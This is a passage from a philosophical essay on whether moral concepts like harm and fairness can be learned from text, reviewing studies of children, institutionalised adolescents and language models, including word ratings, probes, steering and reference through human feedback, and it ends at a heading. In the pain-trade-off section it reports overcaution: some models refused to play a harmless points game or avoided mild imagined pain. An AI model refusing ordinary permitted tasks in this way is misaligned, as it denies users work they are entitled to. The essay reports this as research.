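One example was sometimes enough for this. The size principle doesn't fully explain that, because a single example makes the boy's narrow rule only twice as likely. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have noticed that most rules forbid doing things rather than letting them happen, and expect the next rule to be the same. The rival explanation is that people are born with this expectation. In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the approach to other features of moral systems, including a principle of liberty. Partington, Nichols and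 Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, argue that people can learn, without any tribal bias, that a norm applies only to one group.

This supports the idea that fairness norms can be learned from text. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* notes that cultures differ in how far they favour equal shares or shares according to merit. A learner with enough examples could work out which norm people follow where, without having stood in the queue itself. But the calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample. If teachers tell off only the pushers because bystanders are hard to spot, the boy will draw the wrong conclusion, and text is skewed in much the same way.

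The size principle also selects only among rules the learner has already thought of. The boy needs the ideas of a queue, a turn and standing by before he can compare the two rules. The people in the experiments had dealt with rules all their lives, so their success doesn't show that a learner could start from examples alone.

In earlier work, Nichols argued that children learn rules from other people, but that rules against acts that arouse strong emotion come to seem independent of authority. As evidence, he found that people think it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the hosts allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting affected other guests badly, and those participants were more likely to say that the hosts couldn't make it all right.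 If this judgment about the other guests, rather than disgust, explains why people think the hosts' permission doesn't matter, a learner without feelings could also distinguish rules that authority can change from rules it can't.

### Adolescents who grew up in institutions

Because nobody can raise a child without social life to see whether she learns what "unfair" means, the nearest evidence comes from children whose social lives have been badly disrupted. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018), in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, compared 35 boys aged 12 to 19 from an institution in Cali, Colombia, with 22 boys of similar age who lived with their families. The study is about harm rather than how things are divided, but blaming people for accidents is a common way of treating them unfairly.

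The boys read short stories and rated what the character did from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). The two groups gave similar ratings to intentional harm, failed attempts at harm and harmless acts, but the boys from the institution judged accidents less permissible. In a second test, with pictures, these boys also wanted more punishment for accidents. Liane Young and her colleagues found the opposite in psychopathic offenders.

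The two groups reported similar concern for the victims, so a lack of feeling is an unlikely explanation. But the boys from the institution scored lower (7.8 against 10.1 out of 17) on a test of judging what people think or feel from photographs of their eyes. Boys who did worse on this test tended to judge accidents more harshly. Baez and colleagues therefore suggest that the boys from the institution had trouble taking a person's innocent intentions into account.

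The study can't show that a lack of social life caused the difference. The boys had entered the institution because of extreme poverty, neglect or abuse, and any of these might affect how a boy judges accidents. For example, a boy whose father hit him and then called it an accident has reason to be suspicious. The boys were also about ten on average when they entered, and they went to school and lived among other boys, so they had plenty of social life of some kind. They also did worse than the comparison group on tests of planning and self-control, although the difference in how they judged accidents remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

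Even if disrupted relationships caused the boys' difficulty, they clearly had moral concepts. They condemned intentional harm as firmly as others did, and had difficulty only when they had to weigh an innocent intention against a bad result.

### A learner that has only read about disputes

A learner that has read about millions of disputes over wills, parking spaces and chores, but has never been party to one, could almost certainly know the rules of fairness. People state these rules constantly, and Nichols's work suggests how a learner could infer the unstated ones from examples.

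A learner with only text could probably also recognise many unfair acts under new descriptions. To see what is wrong with the half-past-five meeting, it needs to know that nurseries close, that a father can't leave his son on the step, and that the manager could have asked first, all of which is in text. Turiel's own account partly supports this, since he says a child can learn from an event "either as an observer or participant". But his observer, unlike this learner, sees the other child fall off the swing and has been hurt herself.

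A learner's judgment is likely to be least reliable when the description it is given is unfair. If Nora writes to an advice column, she will mention the six years of nursing and may forget that she lived in the house rent-free. People who have been in quarrels know how easily this happens, because someone has contradicted their version. *Being hurt and hurting others* (2005), a study of children's conflicts, points out that children both hurt others and get hurt, and argues that their judgments of right and wrong don't tell us enough about their moral lives. A learner can read about both sides of a quarrel and come to expect that Nora has left something out, but it can't ask Ruth what that was.

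The learner can't have been treated unfairly if nothing has ever been at stake for it. How much this matters depends on what we want the learner to do. We let judges rule on kinds of disputes they have never been in, and require them to step aside if they have a stake in the outcome, so judging well doesn't require having been wronged in the same way. But all judges have been in some dispute, so we can't tell from their success how well someone who had never been in one would judge.

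## What language models have learned about harm and emotion

Language models have presumably never felt anything or quarrelled with anyone, so they are a better test than human volunteers of what a learner can get from words. Researchers have asked models to rate words and list associations with a word, looked for moral categories in their internal states, and offered them points for accepting imaginary pain.

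### Rating words

Psychologists often study what words mean to people by having them rate long lists of words. Someone might rate "funeral" for valence, from very bad to very good, and then for how much it involves smell. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings of about 4,442 words came from two surveys with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models received the same instructions as the participants and rated the words four times.

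The surveys covered 18 dimensions. Seven of them, including valence and how exciting or calming a word is, don't mention a particular sense or movement. Six ask how much people experience something through a sense, including sensations inside the body, and five ask how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the foot or the mouth. For each dimension, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model and the participants put the words in the same order. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports these figures for the OpenAI models:

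| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Seven non-sensory dimensions (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven sensory and movement dimensions (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Foot and leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of each model with individual people, using the agreement between two people as the standard. They found no evidence that the model did worse than another person in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory dimensions, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The six sensory and movement results were all GPT-4's. One was for sensations inside the body, the dimension closest to pain, on which the other three models were far behind.

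Models unsurprisingly learn valence well, since people constantly write about what they enjoy and what they dread. People have much less reason to mention that they bend their knees to sit down at a funeral. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is hard to learn from text partly for this reason, and partly because knowledge of it may depend more on having a body. They also warn that valence may be closely tied to the body, although its definition doesn't mention one. A person may rate "agony" as very bad because she remembers being in agony, while a model gives it the same rating because of what people write, so a correlation between their ratings doesn't show that they reached them in the same way.

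Newer models match people's sensory ratings much more closely. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested leading models from early 2026 on a different set of 751 nouns. On the sensory dimensions, ratings from the strongest Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with people's ratings. Qwen3 8B, a small model trained without images, reached 0.81. The leading models still had difficulty with the one question about movement, where correlations ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The poor sensory ratings of 2023 were therefore mostly a weakness of those particular models rather than a limit on what models can learn from text.

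It is also easy to train a model to give good ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of 2,358 words. They then measured how closely the model agreed with people about which other words are alike in these respects. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. But when the researchers trained the model on sensory information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings hardly improved, and those for sensations inside the body didn't improve at all.

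A large improvement in ratings is evidence that people's judgments about these experiences follow patterns a learner can pick up from other people's answers. It is poor evidence that the learner has come closer to having the experiences it rates, since nobody thinks this training gave GPT-4o-mini new sensations.

### Listing what comes to mind

When researchers ask people to rate a word, they tell them which aspect of it to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues tested which aspects models mention without being told. They repeated, with models, a German study in which people read abstract nouns and listed whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind. The example in the instructions was "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun".

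The researchers gave English translations of 293 of these nouns to 21 models and asked for four answers per noun, repeating this ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories. A hug is something people can see and feel, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is only a verbal association with sympathy. If H(w, c) is the share of people's answers to word w that fall into category c, and M(w, c) is the model's share, the score is

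score = ¼ Σ_c corr_w(H(w, c), M(w, c)).

For each of the four categories, the researchers checked whether the model used it for the same words as people did, then averaged the four correlations. A model whose answers mentioned feelings as often as people's did would still score badly if they mentioned them for "bureaucracy" and not for "grief".

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.375. The researchers estimated that a second group of people would score about 0.97. The table shows how three leading models did, with their results on the rating task for comparison.

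| | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming feelings or internal states | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Verbal associations | 26.0% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Listing score | about 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Rating score | about 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Larger models were no better. Qwen3 8B scored 0.373, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B and well above the three models in the table. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, perhaps because their developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Combining the answers of all 21 models gave a score of only 0.39.

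This result may partly reflect differences between what German speakers associate with these words and what English text does, but a second comparison, using an English study, found almost the same thing. People in that study gave clues to help someone guess a word. On its 235 abstract words, no model scored above 0.37, while the figure for people was 0.92. The models also had trouble with concrete words, though less, scoring between 0.36 and 0.53.

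Sorting the answers also takes judgment. Two of the researchers sorted 2,077 answers by hand and agreed on only 69% of them. But replacing the sorting model's labels with human ones changed the scores by about 0.01 on average, far less than the difference between models and people.

### Why models rate feelings well but rarely mention them

In the rating task, models and people scored statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7. The statements covered 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality and social life. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came within about 0.11 of the estimated human score. Small models did nearly as well as large ones on statements about feelings, thought and morality, but not on those about the senses.

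The rating and listing tasks used mostly different words, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the models' results on the 93 words the tasks shared, using only the categories that both covered. The models reached 78% of the highest score possible given how much people agreed with each other when rating, and 32% when listing. The choice of words therefore doesn't explain the difference.

A more likely explanation is that the tasks measure different things. Suppose a neurologist who has never had a migraine and one of her patients each write down the first four words that "migraine" brings to mind. She writes "aura", "triptans", "neurology" and "headache", and he writes "dark", "sick", "dread" and "Sunday". If they then rated how strongly migraines are connected with feeling ill, both would give the same high number. Her list shows that other things occur to her first, not that she is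 ignorant of what migraines do to people.

The models' training may also have taught them to answer like a reference book. Developers usually train chatbots to give helpful and accurate answers, and a helpful answer about "grief" might well start with mourning and bereavement before it gets to a lump in the throat. Chlapanis and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They compared two chat models with versions that had been through text prediction only. With the same prompt, the text-only versions scored higher, at 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B. They also mentioned internal states more often, in 23.9% and 22.5% of answers. However, they gave just as many verbal associations, or more.
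- They told three models not to aim for completeness and to write the first things an ordinary person would think of. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.27 to 0.34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.26 to 0.30, but GPT-5.4 hardly changed.
- They asked for twelve answers instead of four, in case the feelings came later in the list. Internal states still made up no more than about half the human share.

Chat training therefore accounts for some of the difference but probably not most of it. The comparison is imperfect because models without chat training need several worked examples to do the task, and the examples influence their answers.

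The researchers also told the models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" each thing. All three models' responses then became less like people's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 0.16. A model can hardly follow this instruction honestly, so it probably invents a scene, whose details may differ from those people remember.

Moral life depends a great deal on what comes to mind unprompted. If a woman asks a chatbot to shorten a message breaking off her engagement, the chatbot has to notice by itself that cutting the paragraph where she tells her fiancé he did nothing wrong would hurt him. Chlapanis and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and a whole message suggests feelings far more strongly than a single noun does. But their result is a reason to test whether models notice harm that nobody has pointed out, which is what Danziger's pain-free patients found hardest.

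### Directions for harm inside a model

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model when it processes a text about harm. At each stage of processing, or layer, the model's internal state is a vector h, which in a small model might have 2,048 numbers. A linear probe is a simple test that someone trains to read information from this vector. It calculates

score = w · h + b

and classifies the text as, say, being about harm if the score is positive. Training adjusts only w and b, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The vector w points in the direction in which texts about harm differ most usefully from other texts, so researchers speak of a "direction for harm".

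In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained such probes on small models that had only learned to predict text. The probes covered six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care and harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each category had 40 pairs of similar sentences, one with moral content and one neutral. A pair might be "He kicked the dog until it whimpered" and "He walked the dog until it rained". Each probe trained on 32 pairs and classified the sentences in the other eight.

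All six probes classified every test sentence correctly in at least one layer, but even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The probes also did better than chance in the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine words, so they may have been detecting words like "kicked" more than an understanding of what happened to the dog.

Reblitz-Richardson was more interested in how the six directions relate to one another. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammatical number, it was 0.013. The model therefore seems to distinguish the moral categories while also representing something they have in common. This might be morality or emotional charge, since the acts in the sentences, such as kicking a dog or betraying a friend, are upsetting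 as well as wrong. A comparison with upsetting sentences that involve no wrongdoing, such as one about a storm killing a farmer's sheep, could separate the two. Reblitz-Richardson recommends this kind of comparison but did not make one.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* studied 14 larger models and found the directions without training a probe. Its researchers averaged a model's internal states over roughly 200 short stories about one concern, such as care, and subtracted the average for other stories:

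v = mean(h for care stories) − mean(h for other stories).

They then checked whether Reddit posts that human readers had labelled as being about care lay further along v than other posts did. This worked for all five concerns they tested and in all seven models trained only to predict text, so models acquire these directions before anyone trains them to behave well. The separation was often modest. In a random pair of one labelled post and one other post, the labelled post lay further along the direction more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but in the weakest cases perhaps not much more than 55%.

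In one Llama model, researchers divided the direction for care into smaller features. Some responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, though no one had explicitly trained the model to separate the two.

The researchers also tested whether the directions affect what models do. They added a multiple of v to the model's internal state while it answered a questionnaire about moral values:

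h′ = h + αv.

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers moved steadily towards the concern when α was positive and away from it when α was negative. The model's answers therefore depend on the direction. But a push towards texts about caring would make a model agree more with statements about caring even if it had a poor idea of what hurts people. A more telling experiment would test whether the same push helps a model recognise that a worker who has gone quiet since a fall is injured.

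Both studies relied partly on sentences that other language models wrote, so the directions may reflect how models write about harm, though people checked the stories in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. The Reddit posts reduce this risk because people wrote them. Reblitz-Richardson's check was less reassuring, because the direction for care that he got from published stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with his original one. However, he used only five stories for each concern, so the new direction was bound to be imprecise.

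Studies of emotion have found similar results. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues that found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they used a similar method on two of Google's Gemma models. Some of the features tracked people's ratings of words better than the model's own ratings did. When they artificially strengthened a feature connected with internal states, the model named such states 9.4% more often in the listing task. They treat this as a check that they had found the right feature, not as a way of making the model more like people.

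A direction for harm shows that a model sorts texts by whether they are about harm, and that this sorting influences its answers. This is much of what we would expect from a learner with a third-person concept of suffering. It doesn't show whether the model tracks harm itself or only what people write about harm, a problem the "Warsaw" example also had. It also isn't evidence that the model feels anything, since a vet's database could sort case notes by how much the animals suffered without feeling anything.

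### Points against imaginary pain

Pain matters to people partly because they will give things up to avoid it. Biologists use this to study animals, for example by checking whether an animal will put up with more cold to get better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues adapted the method for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024). In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3, gets that many points, and is told to get as many points as possible. It is also told that it will feel a moment of pain if it picks 3. The researchers varied the pain's intensity from 1 to 10, or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times on nine models. When pain wasn't mentioned, all nine picked 3 every time.

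The researchers estimated how the probability of picking 3 depends on the intensity x:

P(3) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x)).

If a model is sensitive to the pain, β₁ is negative, and the model switches from mostly picking 3 to mostly avoiding it at x = −β₀/β₁. On the number scale, three models made this switch: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+. Each extra unit of pain divided the odds that GPT-4o would pick 3 by about five.

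Other models showed no such balance. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided option 3 however mild the pain. Keeling and colleagues think safety training may explain this, since developers train models not to encourage dangerous behaviour. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of the runs where the threatened penalty was "extremely intense" pain. It also often refused when the game offered intense pleasure, and in one refusal it mentioned addictive substances.

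The number scale is an easy test of the concept of pain, because a model could pass it by knowing that 9 is more than 2 and that pain should be avoided. The word scale also requires knowing how strong each word is, and some models made mistakes on it. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus was much less likely to refuse to play when the pain was "excruciating" than when it was "extremely intense". Keeling and colleagues suggest that these models didn't register the researchers' ordering of the words. If so, models that could write at length about torture misjudged the strength of a common pain word when they had to act on it. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may not make this mistake.

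Keeling and colleagues describe two ways to explain a trade-off, and they don't present the game as a test of whether models can feel. The model may have a detailed representation of how strongly pain motivates people, and use it to imitate a person without being motivated itself. Or the representation may motivate the model, though that would leave open whether the motivation feels like anything. Imitation seems more likely in this game, because nothing happens to the model whichever number it picks. Even if they were only imitating people, the models that made trade-offs have learned that people accept a little pain, but not a lot, to get something they want, which is an important part of the third-person concept.

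A later study, *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), avoids the words "pain" and "pleasure", since a model may rely on their everyday meaning or just compare intensities. It instead uses scenarios with consequences that might matter to an AI system. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines the internal states of one Gemma model as it plays a version of Keeling's game, which could help to separate the two explanations. More recent papers include *The Pain Axis* (2026) and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026). A replication of one of the experiments in *The Pain Axis* has already appeared under the title "Steering, not relief-seeking".

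### Which results a defender of necessary experience could accept

Someone who thinks moral concepts require experience can accept nearly all of these findings, but which ones are hard to reconcile with her view depends on what she thinks experience provides.

If she agrees with Kahane that we learn *why* pain is bad by feeling it, none of these results counts against her view. A model can rate "agony" at the bottom of a scale, have a direction for suffering in its activations and give up a point to avoid pain of 9 out of 10, all without knowing what makes agony bad. But then no rating, list or probe could ever count against her view, so she can't cite the models' failures, such as not mentioning feelings, as support for it either.

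Véliz's position is slightly different because she also predicts how a system without feeling would behave. She expects it to rely on proxies such as frowns and tears, and to go wrong in unfamiliar cases. She could accept the high correlations for valence, since the surveys ask about familiar words whose good or bad associations appear throughout the text that models train on. She could also cite the listing results and the confusion over "excruciating" as the kind of error she would expect. But she would have to explain why models are relatively good at rating emotion and morality, and worst at rating movement. If missing experience were the main source of error, feelings should be among the hardest things to learn. Models seem instead to do well on whatever people write about often.

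The results are hardest to reconcile with Rodogno's view that having a concept means being able to use it correctly, and that this requires moral emotions. If models have no emotions, then by rating and sorting Reddit posts they have at least partly succeeded at something he thinks they can't fully master. He can reply that these tasks are too easy, and it's true that none of them tests whether a model can tell when guilt or anger is warranted. But he would then have to accept that success on a harder test could prove him wrong.

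The listing results would be much more useful if someone gave the same task to people with congenital insensitivity to pain. If these patients named feelings as often as other people do, and for the same words, a lack of bodily pain could not by itself explain why the models' lists include so few. If the patients' lists looked more like the models', the case for grounding moral concepts in experience would be considerably stronger.

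## Whether images, human feedback or a vulnerable body supply what text lacks

Suppose a care home uses an AI system to watch over Arthur, who can no longer speak after a stroke. When the carers turn him in bed, he screws up his face. A system that had learned only from text could fall short in several ways. It might lack reference, meaning that its word "pain" is not about Arthur's pain, or about anything. It might lack recognition, knowing a great deal about pain but failing to see it in his face. Or it might lack the felt badness of pain, so that it sees he is in pain and tells the carers to be gentler, but knows what is bad about pain only from what people have written.

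Developers already train most models with images and human feedback, and some neuroscientists want to add a body that can break down. An addition that fixes one of these failures may not help with the others.

### What images changed in the rating studies

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, which seemed to help it rate words more as people do. When Xu and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly people experience things by sight, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with people's, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.76. For ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine, the correlations were 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

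To check whether images were responsible, the researchers used people's ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 dimensions relates to sight, then compared this with how much GPT-4 had improved on each one. GPT-4 had generally improved more on the dimensions more closely related to sight (a correlation of 0.77). This pattern disappeared or reversed when they repeated the analysis, replacing the visual dimension with ones that have little to do with sight.

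This is decent evidence, but OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ, and GPT-4 may have improved for other reasons. Images are not necessary for good sensory ratings, since the text-only Qwen3 8B later produced good ones too. Images could also add very little on valence, because GPT-3.5's ratings were already close to people's.

Chlapanis and colleagues made a closer comparison, between two sizes of Qwen3 and their versions that also take images. The table gives the models' scores for rating words and shows how the score for listing associations differed in the version with images.

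| Model size | Rating score, text only | Rating score, with images | Difference in listing score | Difference for sensory and movement answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.507 | 0.457 | −0.019 | +0.009 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.703 | 0.517 | −0.100 | −0.038 |

The versions with images did worse on almost everything, including sensory answers at the larger model size. Chlapanis and colleagues call the comparison suggestive rather than causal, because the paired models may also differ in their other training. The results therefore don't establish that images hurt performance, but if pictures were the main thing missing from text, the versions with images should have done better.

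Images may not help much with learning moral words. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues, in which visual training brought models closer to people's judgments of concrete words but did little for abstract ones. A photograph can show what a bruise looks like, but it is hard to think of one that would teach someone what betrayal is.

### Judging a scene from a picture

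*Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (Jeong et al., 2022) tested whether a model can recognise moral wrongs in pictures, which word ratings don't measure. The study used CLIP, an OpenAI model that gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. The researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors for sentences that people had labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable, without using any pictures. When they then gave it CLIP's vectors for pictures, its classifications agreed fairly well with people's judgments.

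This classifier learned everything it knew about right and wrong from labelled sentences. CLIP's training on pictures only connected what was happening in a scene to the words for it. This somewhat supports the idea that a learner can acquire moral words from text and needs only a modest connection to the visible world to use them there.

A later benchmark, *M³oralBench* (2024), covers more kinds of wrongdoing. It uses pictures that an image generator made from short written descriptions of moral violations, and it found notable weaknesses in the ten models tested, though those models are now old. The method also favours wrongs that are easy to draw, and many are not. For example, a picture of a carer hurting Arthur through carelessness would look the same as one of a carer who can't avoid hurting him while changing his sheets.

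Better training data could improve recognition a good deal. If developers collected a million clips of people getting hurt, each with the injured person's own rating of the pain from 0 to 10, a model could learn that a certain tightening around the eyes goes with a 7. It might then recognize pain in Arthur's face better than his carers do.

But nothing in a clip rated 7 shows that a 7 is worse than a 2. The training would have worked the same way if the numbers had measured enjoyment. The model would also see people pull away and call for help, so it could learn that they try to avoid whatever gets high numbers. But this avoidance is part of the third-person concept of pain, which text already teaches well. Anyone who agrees with Kahane that we learn why pain is bad by feeling it will say that adding more clips would not supply this.

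Seeing injuries doesn't guarantee recognizing how painful they are, either. Danziger's patients, who cannot feel pain, had presumably seen plenty of accidents and still underestimated the pain of the injuries in video clips. But they had no pain ratings to learn from, so a model trained on a million rated clips might do better.

### How feedback training could give a model reference

Reference is a different matter, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can have it without any images. Their argument from human feedback runs roughly as follows:

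1. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection has given it the function of doing so.
2. People who live in the world write the text that models learn from, so a model's internal states can carry information about the world at second hand.
3. Feedback training strengthens the internal states that help a model to give the answers people prefer.
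4. When people prefer answers for being true, helpful or harmless, success depends on how things are in the world and not only on which words go together.
5. So feedback training gives some of the model's states the function of carrying information about the world.
6. So those states are about the world.

The first step follows teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers developed mainly to explain how animals represent the world. Certain cells in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they do. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function and so misrepresents what is in front of the animal. Information alone can't explain this kind of error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything.

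Much of what people know comes to them through other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, yet people manage to talk about it. Step 2 may therefore be less weak than it looks, even though the model's connection to the world runs entirely through other people.

They explain steps 3 to 5 with an example in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Even a chatbot that still invents things can have states about the world, as long as training selected those states because they carry information about it.

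Developers most often train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all three standards concern the world. Of the three, harmlessness bears on moral words. Suppose a user asks whether she can pour an ammonia cleaner into a toilet that still has bleach in it. People prefer a warning that the mixture gives off a gas that injures the lungs over an answer that tells her to go ahead. If the warning depended on an internal state that carries the information that such gases hurt people, training on this preference will strengthen that state. By their argument, the state then has the function of tracking harm, and the model's word "harmful" is about harm, without the model needing senses or a body.

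### Why images and bodies are not enough for reference

The same account explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are sufficient. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. Training preserves an internal state that responds to bruises because that state helps CLIP find the right caption, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear reason to think it acquires any further function. When developers attach an image-processing system to an existing language model, the combined system has whatever reference the language model already had.

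Coelho Mollo and Millière say much the same about some robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds. If the robot dropped Arthur on the floor, the language model's parameters would not change. In a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues, by contrast, an agent in a simulated room looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax". It then got a reward for picking up the right object when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states refer to the objects in its simulated world, because its training depended on success with them. In their post for the Brains Blog, they add that some recent robots learn in a similar way, from training that links perception and action to success.

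The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that feedback training should determine whether a model's states are about the world, since it only refines a model that is already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states are about anything, since some very simple animals have such states.

They accept that if a computer filled a new model with random numbers that happened to match a trained chatbot's parameters exactly, only the trained chatbot would refer to harm, because the new model has no history of selection. The two models would still give the same answers to every question about bleach, so feedback could give the word "harm" its reference without making a model any better at identifying harm.

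Models seem to learn to recognize harm mostly without human feedback, since they already have a direction for harm in their activations before any feedback training. Feedback may strengthen this direction or connect it to refusals.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. For moral words, reference makes it possible for a model to be wrong about what the words refer to, such as harm. A model that calls the painful way of trimming puppies' claws harmless is wrong about puppies only if its states are about harm and not just about text.

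### Harm or the raters' disapproval

What people reward in feedback training is an answer they approve of, and a harmful answer can win approval. The usual method makes this easy to see. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. A standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a probability of one half. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. No term in the formula stands for harm, which can affect the scores only by affecting what people choose.

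Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that human feedback differs from the natural selection that shaped animals. A frog snaps at small dark things that cross its view. Frogs whose detectors responded to shadows and pellets went hungry, so their environment selected for detectors that found food. With a language model, people reading text in effect do the selecting, and the model "borrows its world-connection from the raters". The raters use their knowledge of the world to judge an answer, but only the judgment passes into the model.

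We borrow our reference to uranium too, so borrowing alone isn't a decisive objection. The more serious problem is that, judged by what training rewards, the state's function looks more like detecting disapproval than detecting harm. A pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed a frog, which is a reason to say that the frog's detector is for flies. But a model gets the same reward for an answer that raters wrongly think harmless as for one that is harmless. If raters believe that the painful way of trimming claws is fine, training will reward the model for recommending it and may penalise a correct warning as unnecessary.

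One can reply that children also learn moral words partly through approval and disapproval. The four-year-old whose brother twisted her arm learned "cruel" from her mother's anger, but the word describes what her brother did, which is what her mother was angry about. Raters' disapproval of the advice about bleach is likewise a response to the danger. The comparison helps only up to a point, because the girl could also feel her own sore arm. If her mother had laughed, the girl would still have had a reason to think something was wrong.

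Selection also continues after the rating is done. If people follow an approved answer and end up in hospital, developers who hear about it will probably change the instructions to raters and retrain the model. Harm itself then helps determine which internal states survive. This only works for harms that somebody notices and reports, so it covers poisonous gas much better than it covers the puppies, or a user who feels slightly more worthless after every conversation. Feedback training therefore seems to give a model states with the function of tracking harm where raters and developers can find out about the harm. Where they can't, probably nothing in the training determines whether the states track harm or disapproval.

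The states may also track something we have no word for. Raters mark down dangerous advice, but they also mark down insults, obscenity and answers that could get a company sued. A model might represent all of these as a single category. Such a category would partly fit the behaviour of Claude 3 Opus, which often refused to play Keeling and colleagues' game when it offered intense pleasure. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this possibility in general terms in their Brains Blog post, writing that a model's contents may be "partly or fully alien". A state that responds to everything raters dislike would still be about something in the world, but it would not be the concept of harm.

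Cojocariu also gives a weaker argument, in which settlers take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use the word "outside" differently, because it now means a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself. But a current chatbot that was told it was on Mars would be unlikely to recommend fresh air, since its training text includes plenty about the Martian atmosphere. A model that wasn't told about the move would be out of date, but so is a traveller who wakes up in the wrong town. His thoughts are still about towns, so being out of date doesn't show that the model's states are only about text.

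Both arguments rest on Cojocariu's view that reference starts from an organism's own encounters with things that matter to it. A child has stroked cats and been scratched by them before she learns the word "cat", which then attaches to a pattern of experience she already has. Cojocariu therefore agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that images are neither necessary nor sufficient, but for a very different reason. A model that processes huge batches of photographs in parallel doesn't encounter things one after another from its own point of view, and none of them matter to it. If models lack such encounters, the remedy would have to be a learner for which things can go well or badly.

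### Machines that have to keep themselves going

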